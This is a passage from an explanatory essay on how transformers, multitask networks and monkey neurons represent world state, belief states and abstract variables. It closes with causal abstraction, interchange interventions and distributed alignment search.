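The choice of training data made a similar difference in Othello, a board game in which players place discs on 64 squares and flip their opponent's discs. A transformer trained on championship games scored 0.00 on compression, while one trained on randomly generated legal games scored 0.98. Vafa and colleagues also tested language models of the time on puzzles about how three people were seated. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues determined the answer. But when two sets of clues left the same seating arrangements open, its answers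 about the further clues they tried all matched in only 21% of cases.

*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) complicates the conclusion about the taxi models by reporting a "highly faithful internal map" of Manhattan inside the random-walk model. The drawing could still come out tangled if the model has the right map but the wrong estimate of where the taxi is. It would then suggest turns that are legal somewhere else, and the reconstruction would draw them as false streets. The comparison with relabelled turns does not rule this out, because a relabelled turn leaves the rest of the route correct, whereas a wrong estimate of the position can cause several mistakes in a row. *World Modeling in Transformers* argues that neither good behaviour nor a faithful representation is enough on its own to show whether a transformer models its world.

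*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trains a transformer to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token. On the taxi data, this gave a compression score of 0.71, the highest of the four training methods compared, and a more accurate reconstructed map. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that predicting several tokens at once also improves compression on the shortest-path data. Both results suggest that part of the problem comes from training the model to predict only one token at a time, not from the transformer design.

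### Causal states and belief states

Two histories can allow the same continuations but make them likely to different degrees. A field called computational mechanics, which studies how well one can predict a random process, takes this into account. Two histories belong to the same causal state when they give the same probability to every possible future:

P(future | s) = P(future | t)

Shalizi and Crutchfield prove in *Computational Mechanics* that causal states are a minimal sufficient statistic of the past for predicting the future, meaning the smallest set of states that still allows the best possible prediction. The current causal state and the next token determine the next causal state, so this description is autonomous, as physicists want a coarse-grained description of a gas to be. *Software in the natural world* (2024) also describes causal states as a coarse-graining of past trajectories.

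A related idea applies when a hidden process generates the tokens. In a hidden Markov model, the process moves between hidden states at random and produces a token with each move. An observer who knows the rules but sees only the tokens can work out the probability of each hidden state, and this list of probabilities is the observer's belief state. If η_i is the current probability of hidden state i, and T_ij(x) is the probability that the process produces token x and moves from i to j, then after seeing x the new probability of j is

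η′_j = Σ_i η_i T_ij(x) / Σ_i Σ_k η_i T_ik(x)

The belief state determines the probability of every future, so histories with the same belief state are in the same causal state. The converse holds if the hidden process has no redundant states.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a process that repeatedly produces a 0, then a 1, then a random bit. Its hidden states are A (a 0 comes next), B (a 1 comes next) and C (a random bit comes next). An observer who joins at a random moment initially assigns each state a probability of 1/3.

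| Tokens seen | Probability of A, B, C | Chance that the next token is 1 | Chance that the one after it is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1, then 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 0, then 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

An observer who has seen 0 and then 1 knows that the 1 was not a random bit, because a random bit always follows a 1. A random bit must come next, followed by a 0. All three histories give the same prediction for the next token, so someone who only had to predict that token could merge them, but merging them would worsen predictions of the token after it.

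### Belief states in a transformer

Shai and colleagues asked whether transformers keep such distinctions when trained only to predict the next token. They trained small transformers on the output of hidden Markov models, recorded the residual stream activations for every input, and used linear regression to predict the belief state from them. The residual stream is the running total of activations that the residual connections carry from layer to layer.

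With three hidden states, a belief state is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. For a process called Mess3, the possible belief states form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The regression found a plane in the 64-dimensional activation space on which the activations form very nearly this pattern. The pattern emerged gradually during training and also appeared for inputs that the researchers had not used to fit the regression. When they randomly reassigned belief states to inputs, the regression no longer produced the pattern, so it had not forced the activations into the expected shape.

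In Mess3, the next-token probabilities determine the belief state, so a network that represented only those probabilities would produce the same fractal up to a linear transformation. The fractal is therefore not evidence that the network keeps distinctions that the next token does not require.

A second process does test this. It repeatedly produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. Before either random bit, the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But the first random bit is followed by another random bit, whereas the second is followed by a bit that the first two determine. The process has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token prediction.

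The transformer represented belief states differently even when they gave the same next-token predictions. Shai and colleagues compared the distance between each pair of belief states in the transformer's representation with the true distance, and found an R² of 0.95, where 1 would mean that one distance accounts for all the variation in the other. Distances between next-token predictions gave an R² of only 0.31.

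No single layer represented the belief states well, but the activations of all the layers together did. The final layer had lost some of the distinctions between belief states. This does no harm, because a transformer processes later tokens using the activations of earlier layers at past positions, not the final layer's. The final layer only has to supply the next prediction, so it can merge histories that earlier layers must keep separate.

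A recurrent network's current state is its only record of the past, so one can prove that it must keep all these distinctions to predict as well as possible. The proof doesn't carry over directly to a transformer, which has access to the earlier tokens at every step. It also doesn't require the distinctions to be in a form that linear regression can find. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with handmade weights that predicts the three-bit process perfectly but does not represent its belief states linearly. The linear representation in trained transformers is therefore an experimental finding. They also caution that they did not test whether the network uses the belief states they read from it.

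### Belief states in large language models

These experiments used at most five hidden states and three kinds of token, and the hidden process generated all the training data. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) points out that transformers that can track belief states in such a toy language may not track them in a natural language.

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested six open language models with up to about 9 billion parameters. Without training the models on hidden Markov processes, they gave each one a prompt of 20,000 letters from one of 40 such processes, 30 of which they had designed themselves. The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. From then on, linear regression on the best layer's activations could recover the belief states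 with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99.

Part of this success doesn't depend on the full structure of the processes, since in three of the four families the regression also did surprisingly well on activations from sequences whose letters were independent or depended only on the letter before. Balcells and colleagues therefore measured how much better it did on the real sequences, and the difference varied between processes much as the theory predicts. For two families, the activations also gave a better estimate of the belief state than the true next-token probabilities did, so the models had kept more information than they needed to predict the next token.

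They then changed the activations to match a different belief state. When they did this in the last third of the layers, the model's output moved towards the predictions that the new belief state implied. Inserting a random belief state did not have this effect. But every belief state implies particular next-token probabilities, so the change in output could come from the information about those probabilities alone. Balcells and colleagues say they have not resolved whether the rest of the information in the belief state affects later predictions, which is the question that matters for distinctions needed only to predict later tokens.

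There is much less evidence from ordinary text. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched a large pretrained model for groups of features arranged like a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent. According to the paper, such a shape can also arise when features each cover a different part of some other variable. Prediction and intervention both supported the belief-state interpretation for only one group.

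### What a model learns from a few examples

A model may keep a distinction but make little use of it when learning something new. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested which distinctions a trained model favours in new tasks. They call this its inductive bias, meaning the kinds of function it tends to learn when more than one fits the examples.

For Othello, the researchers gave each board position a random label of 0 or 1, trained the model further on 100 labelled games, and examined its guesses for other games. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels. If the model groups games by their current board, two games that have reached the same board should always get the same guess, while guesses for two games with different boards should be unrelated across the sets of labels. A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for treating the same board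 alike and 0.62 for separating different boards, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, although nearly all the moves it suggested in ordinary play were legal.

Vafa and colleagues suspected that the model was grouping boards by their legal next moves. They split pairs of different boards into those with the same legal moves and those with different legal moves. The transformer scored 0.46 at separating boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 at separating boards with different ones. Four other types of network showed the same gap, and so did all five on the row of squares, where squares 2, 3 and 4 have the same legal moves. When they trained models to draw the board, the drawing was often wrong but still had exactly the right legal moves.

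The gap could also arise if the model confused nearby squares, because on the row of five squares, two squares with the same legal moves are 1.3 steps apart on average and other pairs are 2.3. Othello boards with the same legal moves may also be more similar in other ways. The drawings are more direct evidence, but a board with only one or two wrong discs will often have the right legal moves by chance. A stricter test would compare the drawings with real boards that have the same number of randomly placed errors.

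The score of 0.46 is also well above zero, so the transformer did not fully merge boards with the same legal moves. In another test, it had to learn which player had more discs. It was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for a transformer without the Othello training, so it had learned much more about the board than which moves are legal.

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) explains how the same training can produce both tendencies. Reducing the error on the next move directly reinforces features that help predict that move, which pushes the model towards grouping boards by their legal moves. But later predictions also use the activations at earlier positions, so reducing the error on later moves reinforces earlier features that help predict those moves. The same weights also operate at every position, so a feature that is useful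 at one position gets computed at others. In the Othello model, the representation of the full board depends on these indirect effects. Training on the next token therefore doesn't force a network to discard distinctions that matter only for later tokens, but it gives them less direct support.

### Orbits with and without forces

Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further on a small number of examples to predict the gravitational force on a planet, which Newton's law gives as

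F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The predicted forces were poor. A program that searches for formulas to fit a set of numbers found a different meaningless law for each of five samples of solar systems. One of them made the force depend only on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. When the researchers gave a simple method the true positions, velocities and masses, the same search recovered Newton's law every time. They also ran a small test on three language models of 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, without telling them that the numbers were forces, and most of the predictions were again poor.

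The force on a planet depends on its mass, but that mass has almost no effect on the planet's path around a much heavier sun, so a perfect predictor of paths could ignore it. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by giving the model two force values from each orbit they used to find the formula. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, and the results were just as bad.

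In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace the failure to how the 2025 study tokenized its data. The study divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token, so at the start of training two neighbouring positions were as unrelated as two distant ones. In the trained model, linear regression recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86, and points on a circular orbit formed four blurred clusters. A model that represents positions this poorly can't calculate the distance that Newton's law requires.

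Liu and colleagues replaced the bins with continuous numbers and added noise to the training sequences, which made the model less sensitive to its own small errors. Given a long history, the model fitted an ellipse to the whole path, as Johannes Kepler had done before Newton. When they limited it to the most recent positions, it developed representations of the gravitational force instead.

For a single planet and a sun of known mass, these two solutions group histories in the same way. The planet's position and velocity determine its ellipse, and the ellipse determines the velocity once the planet's place on it and direction of travel are known. Both descriptions are therefore enough to predict the orbit, and neither is coarser than the other. They differ in which quantities are easy to read from the activations and reuse in a new task, but this difference does not affect how they group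 histories.

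## Abstract geometry in monkey brains and multitask networks

Two representations can group inputs identically but differ in how easily a decoder can read a variable from them, as the two solutions to the orbit task do. Some neuroscientists define abstraction by this kind of readability. In *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) call a variable abstract if a linear decoder trained to read it under some conditions can also read it under conditions left out of its training. This definition does not require the representation to discard anything.

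### Squares and separate axes

Suppose an animal is in one of two contexts and each trial brings a low or high reward, making four conditions. The table shows two ways neurons could represent them, with one number for each neuron's activity.

| Condition | Square | Separate axes |
|---|---|---|
| context 1, low reward | 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| context 1, high reward | 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| context 2, low reward | 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 |
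| context 2, high reward | 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |

An experimenter trains a decoder to tell the contexts apart using only the low-reward conditions. In the square, these conditions differ only in the first neuron, so the decoder classifies the context as 2 whenever that neuron is above 0.5. This rule also works at high reward. On separate axes, the decoder learns to subtract the first neuron from the third, which gives −1 for context 1 and 1 for context 2. At high reward both of these neurons are silent, so the result is 0 for both contexts and the decoder performs at chance. Context can still be decoded on separate axes if the decoder is trained on all four conditions, because it can then add the last two neurons and subtract the first two, which classifies every condition correctly.

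Cross-condition generalisation performance (CCGP) is a decoder's accuracy on conditions left out of its training, averaged over the possible choices of held-out conditions. Ordinary decoding accuracy is measured on new trials of the conditions used in training, so it would be perfect for both arrangements.

The parallelism score compares the direction in which activity changes between contexts at each reward level. If u_low and u_high are the differences between the two contexts at low and high reward, the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

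(u_low · u_high) / (‖u_low‖ ‖u_high‖)

In the square, both differences are (1, 0), so the score is 1. When each condition has its own axis, the differences are (−1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 0, 1), which are at right angles, so the score is 0. With more conditions, Bernardi and colleagues average the cosine over all pairs of differences. They do this for every way of matching the conditions on one side with those on the other, and report the highest average.

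Shattering dimensionality is a linear decoder's average accuracy over every way of splitting the conditions into two equal groups. Four conditions allow three splits: by context, by reward, and a mixed split that groups opposite corners of the square. No straight line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other, so a linear decoder fails on the mixed split when the conditions form a square, but it succeeds when each condition has its own axis.

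The next table adds two more arrangements. In the first, activity depends only on context, so the conditions form two clusters. The second, the bent square, adds a third neuron to the square. This neuron's activity is 0.5 for high reward in context 2 and 0 otherwise. The values assume no noise and a decoder that guesses when it can't separate the groups.

| Arrangement | CCGP, context | CCGP, reward | Parallelism, context | Shattering dimensionality |
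|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two clusters | 100% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Square | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Bent square | 100% | 100% | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Separate axes | 50% | 50% | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The bent square scores well on every measure, so a representation can generalise to new conditions and still be used to answer many different questions. The mixed split would be harder to read from noisy neurons, because the bend is small.

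Parallel directions do not guarantee generalisation. If contexts 1 and 2 were at (0, 0) and (1, 0) under low reward, and at (2, 1) and (3, 1) under high reward, the parallelism score would be 1. But a decoder trained on the low-reward conditions would assign both high-reward conditions to context 2, because both are above 0.5 on the first neuron. Bernardi and colleagues point out this kind of failure and report measures of both parallelism and generalisation. The Kempner Institute's *How the Brain and AI Reuse Old Knowledge in New Situations* describes a theory that predicts generalisation from measurable features of the geometry. The theory's developers tested it on two types of network and on recordings from rats and monkeys.

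### Context, value and action in monkeys

Bernardi and colleagues trained two monkeys on a task with four familiar images. A monkey held down a button, saw one image, and then had to release the button or keep holding it. For two of the images a correct response earned a drink, and for the other two it only avoided a delay and a repeat of the trial. After every 50 to 70 trials the context switched without any signal, which changed the correct action for all four images and the reward for two.

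After a context switch, the monkeys usually got the first image wrong. But after that they did better than chance on images they had not yet seen in the new context, so they were not relearning each image separately. Bernardi and colleagues note that this does not prove that the monkeys represented context, because a large lookup table of possible trial sequences could produce the same behaviour.

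The researchers recorded 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus, which is important for memory, and in two parts of the prefrontal cortex, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (DLPFC) and the anterior cingulate cortex (ACC). They recorded relatively few neurons at once, so they combined trials from different sessions into an artificial population for each area. Four images in two contexts make eight conditions, and there are 35 ways to split these into two groups of four. Context, value (whether a correct response earned a drink) and action are three of these splits.

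A linear decoder could read nearly all 35 splits in every area, but few splits had a CCGP above chance. Bernardi and colleagues defined chance by moving the eight conditions to random positions and measuring how well decoders generalised there. The table shows which of the three variables were abstract by this standard. The variables describe the previous trial until the monkey's neurons respond to a new image, and the current trial after that.

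| Variable | Hippocampus | DLPFC | ACC |
|---|---|---|---|
| context, before the response | yes | yes | yes |
| value, before | yes | yes | yes |
| action, before | no | yes | yes |
| context, after | yes | no | very weakly |
| value, after | yes | yes | yes |
| action, after | yes | yes | yes |

Ordinary decoding would have missed these differences, because its accuracy for context was about 90% both in the ACC before the response and in the DLPFC after it. On conditions left out of training, accuracy was about 80% in the ACC and at chance in the DLPFC. Looking for clusters would have wrongly suggested that context was abstract only in the hippocampus.

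Shattering dimensionality was between 0.70 and 0.75 before the response and about 0.88 after it. Both values were higher than in simulated populations with the same CCGP whose conditions formed a perfect box, so the recorded geometry was more like a bent square than an exact one. Most neurons responded to combinations of variables, and few to a single one. In *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026) also found mixed responses in people playing a pursuit game. Hippocampal neurons responded to the positions of the player, the prey and the predator and to gaze direction.

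When the monkeys made mistakes, CCGP for context was lower by 0.11 in the hippocampus and by 0.07 in each prefrontal area (DLPFC and ACC). Ordinary decoding accuracy was lower by 0.07 in the hippocampus, 0.06 in the DLPFC and 0.05 in the ACC. These drops in ordinary accuracy were not significant, and Bernardi and colleagues conclude that the geometry is specifically related to performance. But ordinary accuracy fell almost as much as CCGP in the two prefrontal areas, and the estimates for ordinary accuracy were about three times as uncertain. The comparison therefore can't show that errors depend more on the geometry than on how readable context is overall.

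### Networks trained on many tasks

Bernardi and colleagues found similar geometry in an artificial network trained to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd or even and whether it was above 4. From the second of the network's two hidden layers, a linear decoder could read all 35 ways of splitting the eight digits into two groups of four almost perfectly, but only the two splits that the network was trained to report were abstract. They also trained a reinforcement learning network on a simulated version of the monkeys' task. In a considerable fraction of runs, context became abstract in the last layer, although the network neither received context as an input nor was trained to report it.

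*Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks* (Johnston and Fusi, 2023) varied the number of tasks a network learns. The inputs depended on five continuous variables, which Johnston and Fusi scrambled into a representation with close to 200 dimensions. For each task, they drew a random boundary through the space of the five variables and trained the network to classify inputs by which side they were on. They examined the layer just before the outputs.

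With one task, the activations collapsed onto a single dimension and the network discarded most of the other information. This is close to the coarsest partition sufficient for that task. With eight tasks, decoders trained on half the space were right more than 90% of the time on the other half, even for new boundaries. With nine tasks, a linear decoder could also predict the variables' values in the other half with an R² above 0.8, although the network had learned only from yes-or-no answers. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) reports a similar result for recurrent networks. The median R² was 0.96 in regions the decoder had not seen, and 0.97 when it had trained in all regions.

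The discarding account explains part of this change. If every boundary passes through the centre of the space, ten boundaries divide a five-dimensional space into 512 regions, and inputs in different regions require different combinations of answers. A network with ten tasks therefore has to keep many distinctions that a network with one task can drop. But the account doesn't explain why the variables end up along consistent directions. A linear decoder could already perform such tasks well from the scrambled input, so the network could have kept that arrangement.

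Johnston and Fusi attribute the directions to overlap between the tasks. Training strengthens the parts of the representation that help produce the answers, and the answers to all these tasks depend on the same five variables. The strongest part of the representation therefore has about five dimensions, or fewer if there are fewer tasks. To test this, they divided the space into blocks and assigned each block a random answer, so that answers to different tasks had little in common. Networks trained only on these random tasks did not develop abstract geometry for the five variables. Networks trained on 15 ordinary tasks did, even when they also learned more than 45 random ones.

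Wang, Johnston and Fusi (2025) prove a version of this result in *A mathematical theory for understanding when abstract representations emerge in neural networks*. Their networks must report every variable directly, all combinations of the variables are equally common, and training applies a small penalty to large weights. For a range of inputs, including ones on separate axes, the hidden layer is abstract at every global minimum of the training error plus the penalty. A network could answer correctly without an abstract hidden layer, since a linear decoder can read all the variables even when the parallelism score is near zero. The proof covers only global minima, and training may stop before it reaches one.

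### How the directions become parallel

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, calculate how the parallelism score changes during training. Their simplest model is a linear network with one hidden layer, and they assume that its output weights are always the best ones for the current hidden layer. Each input has a shape, square or circle, and a colour, red or blue.

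Let λ_S measure how strongly a representation separates squares from circles. Let λ_SC measure how strongly it separates the mixed split, with red squares and blue circles on one side and blue squares and red circles on the other. If shape and colour enter symmetrically, the parallelism score for shape is

α = (1 − ν) / (1 + ν), where ν = λ_SC / λ_S

Conditions at the corners of a square have ν = 0 and a score of 1. Conditions on separate axes have ν = 1 and a score of 0. The score at the end of training is

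α = (1 − √(ν_x ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x ν_y))

where ν_x is the ratio for the inputs and ν_y is the ratio for the outputs that the network should produce. A network that only has to report shape and colour has ν_y = 0, so its score reaches 1 whatever the inputs are like. If the inputs are on separate axes and the desired outputs have ν_y = 0.25, the final score is 1/3. If the network has to report the mixed split as strongly as shape, ν_y is 1 and the score is 0. This is consistent with the random tasks, which gave networks no reason to arrange inputs by the original variables.

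Adding layers brings the score closer to that of the desired outputs. In the example with ν_y = 0.25, the outputs have a score of 0.6, and going from one hidden layer to four raises the last layer's score from 0.33 to 0.50. If the starting weights are very small, the score rises almost to 1 and stays there for a long time before falling to its final value, so training may end while the geometry still looks perfect. Yang and colleagues found the predicted effects of depth and starting weights in small residual networks trained on pictures of coloured shapes.

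Yang and colleagues prove that, in very wide networks with one hidden layer, non-linear functions that are either smooth and S-shaped or rectifying (including leaky rectification) never increase a positive score and usually lower it. With rectification, the final score also depends more on the inputs. Under some further symmetry assumptions, desired outputs with ν_y = 0 guarantee a score of 1 before the rectification only if ν_x is at most 1. The inputs that Wang and colleagues consider meet this condition.

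This suggests that removing a non-linear function should make directions more parallel. Yang and colleagues tested this prediction on two large transformers: DINOv3, which processes images, and Gemma 4 E2B, a language model. They replaced the non-linear function in the block just before the layer they measured with a function that leaves its input unchanged. In DINOv3, the score for shape, measured on pictures of red and blue cubes and spheres, rose or stayed the same in each of the 24 layers.

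In Gemma 4, they studied 18 pairs of languages, with 80 translated word pairs for each. For English and Spanish, for example, they calculated the difference between the representations of "water" and "agua", did the same for the other word pairs, and averaged the cosines between these differences. They also trained a linear decoder on half of the word pairs to tell the two languages apart, and tested it on the other half.

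| Measure in Gemma 4's final layer | Original | Non-linear function removed |
|---|---|---|
| Average parallelism score | 0.207 | 0.242 |
| Average accuracy on unseen word pairs | 94.4% | 95.3% |

The parallelism score rose for all 18 language pairs, as predicted. The gain in accuracy was small, at 0.9 percentage points, or less than one word per 80-word test. For French and Spanish, accuracy fell by one word. The original parallelism score was far from 1, with an average angle of about 78 degrees between two differences, yet the decoder was right 94% of the time. This is probably because training on 40 word pairs averages out much of what is peculiar to each pair. A decoder that learns from many examples can therefore generalise well even when the parallelism score is low.

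Yang and colleagues also compared two areas of the macaque visual system, V4 and the inferior temporal cortex (IT), which is further from the eye. They used recorded responses to boats, tables, fruits and animals, which differ in whether they are natural and whether they have limbs. Parallelism was higher in IT by about 0.68 for both variables. Decoders for limbs that were trained on natural objects and tested on artificial ones, or the reverse, were right 60% of the time in IT and 37% in V4. The corresponding figures for naturalness were 66% and 39%. The V4 accuracies are below 50%, which means that the direction for each variable tended to reverse from one kind of object to the other.

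### Where the discarding happens

If abstraction means merging cases, a representation that abstracts from reward has to give the same activity for low and high reward. The two clusters do this, but the square and the separate axes keep all four conditions distinct. The square and the separate axes therefore have the same partition, even though CCGP is 100% for the square and 50% for the separate axes. This means a partition can't represent the difference that Bernardi and colleagues measure.

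A network that has to report both context and reward can't merge either of them in a layer that all its outputs depend on. But something that reads this layer can. A linear decoder with weights w gives two activations h and h′ the same total when

w · (h − h′) = 0

This is an equivalence relation on activations. In the square, the context decoder has weights (1, 0), so it merges low with high reward. A reward decoder has weights (0, 1), so it merges the contexts. Neither grouping is coarser than the other, as with mammals and flying animals. Both decoders can still use the same representation because each ignores a different direction in it. The network can therefore keep both distinctions until the last step, as an invertible network can.

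This reconciles the two accounts, but it doesn't explain what is special about the square. When each condition has its own axis, the decoder trained on all four conditions gives −1, −1, 1 and 1, so it also ignores reward. The arrangements differ when the decoder is trained only on the low-reward conditions. With separate axes, it then gives −1, 0, 1 and 0, so at high reward it merges the two contexts it was trained to tell apart. Grouping the conditions by the decoder's output shows which distinctions it drops, while the geometry affects whether it can learn to drop the right ones from only some of the conditions.

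These decoders are also part of the experimenter's analysis. A single weighted sum of the activity of 400 neurons ignores differences along 399 directions, whether or not the brain does anything similar. The discarding account applies only if some later part of the system reads the representation in this way.

In the networks of Johnston and Fusi, the output weights are applied directly to the layer, so a researcher could check whether changing a variable irrelevant to one task leaves that task's weighted sum unchanged. In a brain or in the middle of a transformer, the later steps are usually non-linear and harder to identify. In the monkeys' task, for example, the correct action depends on the image and the context together, so no projection onto context alone could determine it. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that the brain has to mix the two non-linearly, which might explain why context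 stops being abstract in the DLPFC once the image appears. They did not have enough data to examine the brief period in which the monkey makes its decision.

An intervention could test whether a later part of a network reads out context along the same direction at low and high reward. Researchers would estimate the direction from low-reward conditions, then shift the activations along it in high-reward conditions by the usual distance between contexts. The output should change to the correct one for the other context. Shifting the activations along the reward direction should not change an output that depends only on context. This second result would mean little without the first, because an output that did not depend on the layer at all would not change either. If the context shift worked only at low reward, the later part would be reading out context differently at each reward level, even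 if an experimenter's decoder generalised perfectly.

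## Interventions on a network that judges equality

Causal abstraction is a general way to predict how shifting a network's activations should change its output if the network works as suspected. Researchers write down a simple algorithm that the network might be running, intervene on the network and the algorithm in matching ways, and compare the results.

The method treats both as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables with a rule for calculating each one from others, and an intervention replaces a variable's rule with a chosen value. Let L be the network, H the algorithm and i an intervention on the network. Researchers choose a map τ, which turns a complete state of the network into values for the algorithm's variables, and a map ω, which turns interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. H is an abstraction of L when

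τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω covers, where Run gives the values of all the variables at the end of the calculation. In words, intervening on the network and then translating its state gives the same result as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm. This is the commuting square from statistical mechanics, with interventions in place of the passage of time.

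### Copying activations from one input to another

Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate the definition with a handmade network for the four-bit task, in which the answer is yes if the two pairs are both equal or both unequal. Its first hidden layer calculates

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Write a for h₁ + h₂ and b for h₃ + h₄. The second hidden layer calculates ReLU(a − b), ReLU(b − a), a and b, and the output is

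y = ReLU(|a − b| − 0.99(a + b))

An output of zero means yes and a positive output means no. With binary inputs, a is 0 if the first pair is equal and 1 if it is not, and b does the same for the second pair. The output is therefore 0 when a and b are the same and 0.01 when they differ.

The proposed algorithm is the two-step circuit in which B₁ records whether the two members of the first pair are equal, and B₂ does the same for the second pair. Geiger, Harding and Icard match B₁ with h₁ and h₂, and set it to 1 when these two activations are equal. They match B₂ with h₃ and h₄ in the same way. The second hidden layer does not correspond to anything in the algorithm.

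An interchange intervention, also known as activation patching, can test the match. The experimenter records h₁ and h₂ while the network runs on a "source" input, then runs it on a "base" input with h₁ and h₂ replaced by the recorded values. The corresponding step in the algorithm is to take B₁ from the source and B₂ from the base.

| Base | Source | Copied h₁ and h₂ | Network's output | Algorithm's answer |
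|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | none | – | 0 (yes) | yes |
| 0000 | 1000 | 1, 0 | 0.01 (no) | no |
| 0000 | 0100 | 0, 1 | 0.01 (no) | no |
| 0001 | none | – | 0.01 (no) | no |
| 0001 | 1000 | 1, 0 | 0 (yes) | yes |
| 0001 | 0100 | 0, 1 | 0 (yes) | yes |

The sources 1000 and 0100 differ in which bit of the first pair is larger. The first hidden layer keeps this distinction, with activations (1, 0) for one and (0, 1) for the other. But copying either pair of activations has the same effect on the output. The interventions therefore show that the network drops the distinction after the first hidden layer, which correct answers alone could not show.

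There are 256 ways to choose a base and a source. The two copied activations can only be (0, 0), (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the same is true of the two that stay in place, so nine combinations cover every case. The network matches the algorithm in all nine.

The match doesn't extend to every state an experimenter could create. No input makes h₁ and h₂ both positive. If someone set both to 1, they would be equal, so B₁ would count as 1. With an equal second pair, the algorithm's answer would then be yes, but the network's output would be 0.02, which means no. The map τ must therefore exclude this state.

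Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the proportion of interchange interventions after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm. IIA is 100% for this match, but it would be 69% (176 out of 256) if we matched B₁ with h₁ alone. For example, copying h₁ from 0100 copies a zero, so it doesn't transfer the fact that the pair is unequal.

A match can be exact only if network states that τ merges have the same effects on the algorithm's other variables. Kevin Xia and Elias Bareinboim call this the abstract invariance condition in their work on neural causal abstractions. It is conditional irrelevance applied inside a network, because once B₁ is fixed, it makes no difference whether the activations are (1, 0) or (0, 1). If it did, no rule for the algorithm could reproduce the network's behaviour.

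### Grouping variables and translating them

The match in this example is a constructive abstraction. It sorts the network's variables into separate groups, one for each variable of the algorithm and one for the unused network variables. Within each group, a map merges combinations of activations that count as the same value. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that the grouping matters because the commuting condition alone establishes that the network and the algorithm respond alike to matching interventions, but not where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is.

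A translation describes the same system with different variables and loses no information, because it can be reversed. *Causal Abstraction* contrasts this with describing a computer by its assembly code, a list of basic instructions that leaves out details of how the hardware handles bits of memory.

The second circuit for the four-bit task has one variable, D₁, that records whether the first pair is equal, and another, D₂, that computes the final answer. These translate exactly into the variables of the original algorithm if we define B₁ as D₁ and B₂ as whether D₁ and D₂ agree. The interventions translate less naturally. Setting B₁ to 1 in the original algorithm changes one number. In the second circuit, the same intervention requires setting D₁ to 1 and giving D₂ a new rule, so that it reports whether the second pair is equal.

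Geiger, Harding and Icard propose that a system implements an algorithm if some translation of the system has the algorithm as a constructive abstraction. Whether a system qualifies depends on the translations allowed. If every translation is allowed, the second circuit implements the original algorithm, even though changing D₁ alone does not affect the circuit's output.

### Rotating a layer

Trained networks need some translation, because they usually spread a variable over many units. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a small example. A network takes two bits, p and q, and should answer yes only if both are 1. It calculates

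h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q, h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

and answers yes if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. The sum is 1.88 when both bits are 1 and at most 1.28 otherwise, so the network is always right.

Suppose we match p with h₁ and q with h₂. In one case, the base has p = 0 and q = 1, and the source has both bits equal to 1. Taking p from the source should change the output to yes. But copying h₁ from the source gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the network still outputs no. This is the only failure among the 16 combinations of base and source, so IIA is 94% even though the match is wrong.

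The activations h₁ and h₂ are p and q rotated by 20 degrees, so each variable is spread across both units. If we rotate the activations back, copy the coordinate for p and rotate forwards again, the sum is 1.88 and the network answers yes.

In a large network, nobody knows the right rotation in advance, so Geiger, Wu and colleagues look for one using distributed alignment search (DAS). The researcher chooses a layer and how many rotated coordinates should represent each variable. The program repeatedly draws a base and a source, rotates both sets of activations, copies the chosen coordinates, rotates back and compares the network's output with the algorithm's. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation to reduce the mismatch while the network's weights stay fixed.

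Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a network on a version of the equality task with objects in place of bits, which it solved perfectly. They found no constructive abstraction that used sets of the network's units directly, but with DAS they found a rotation with an IIA of 100% for the algorithm that judges each pair and compares the judgements.

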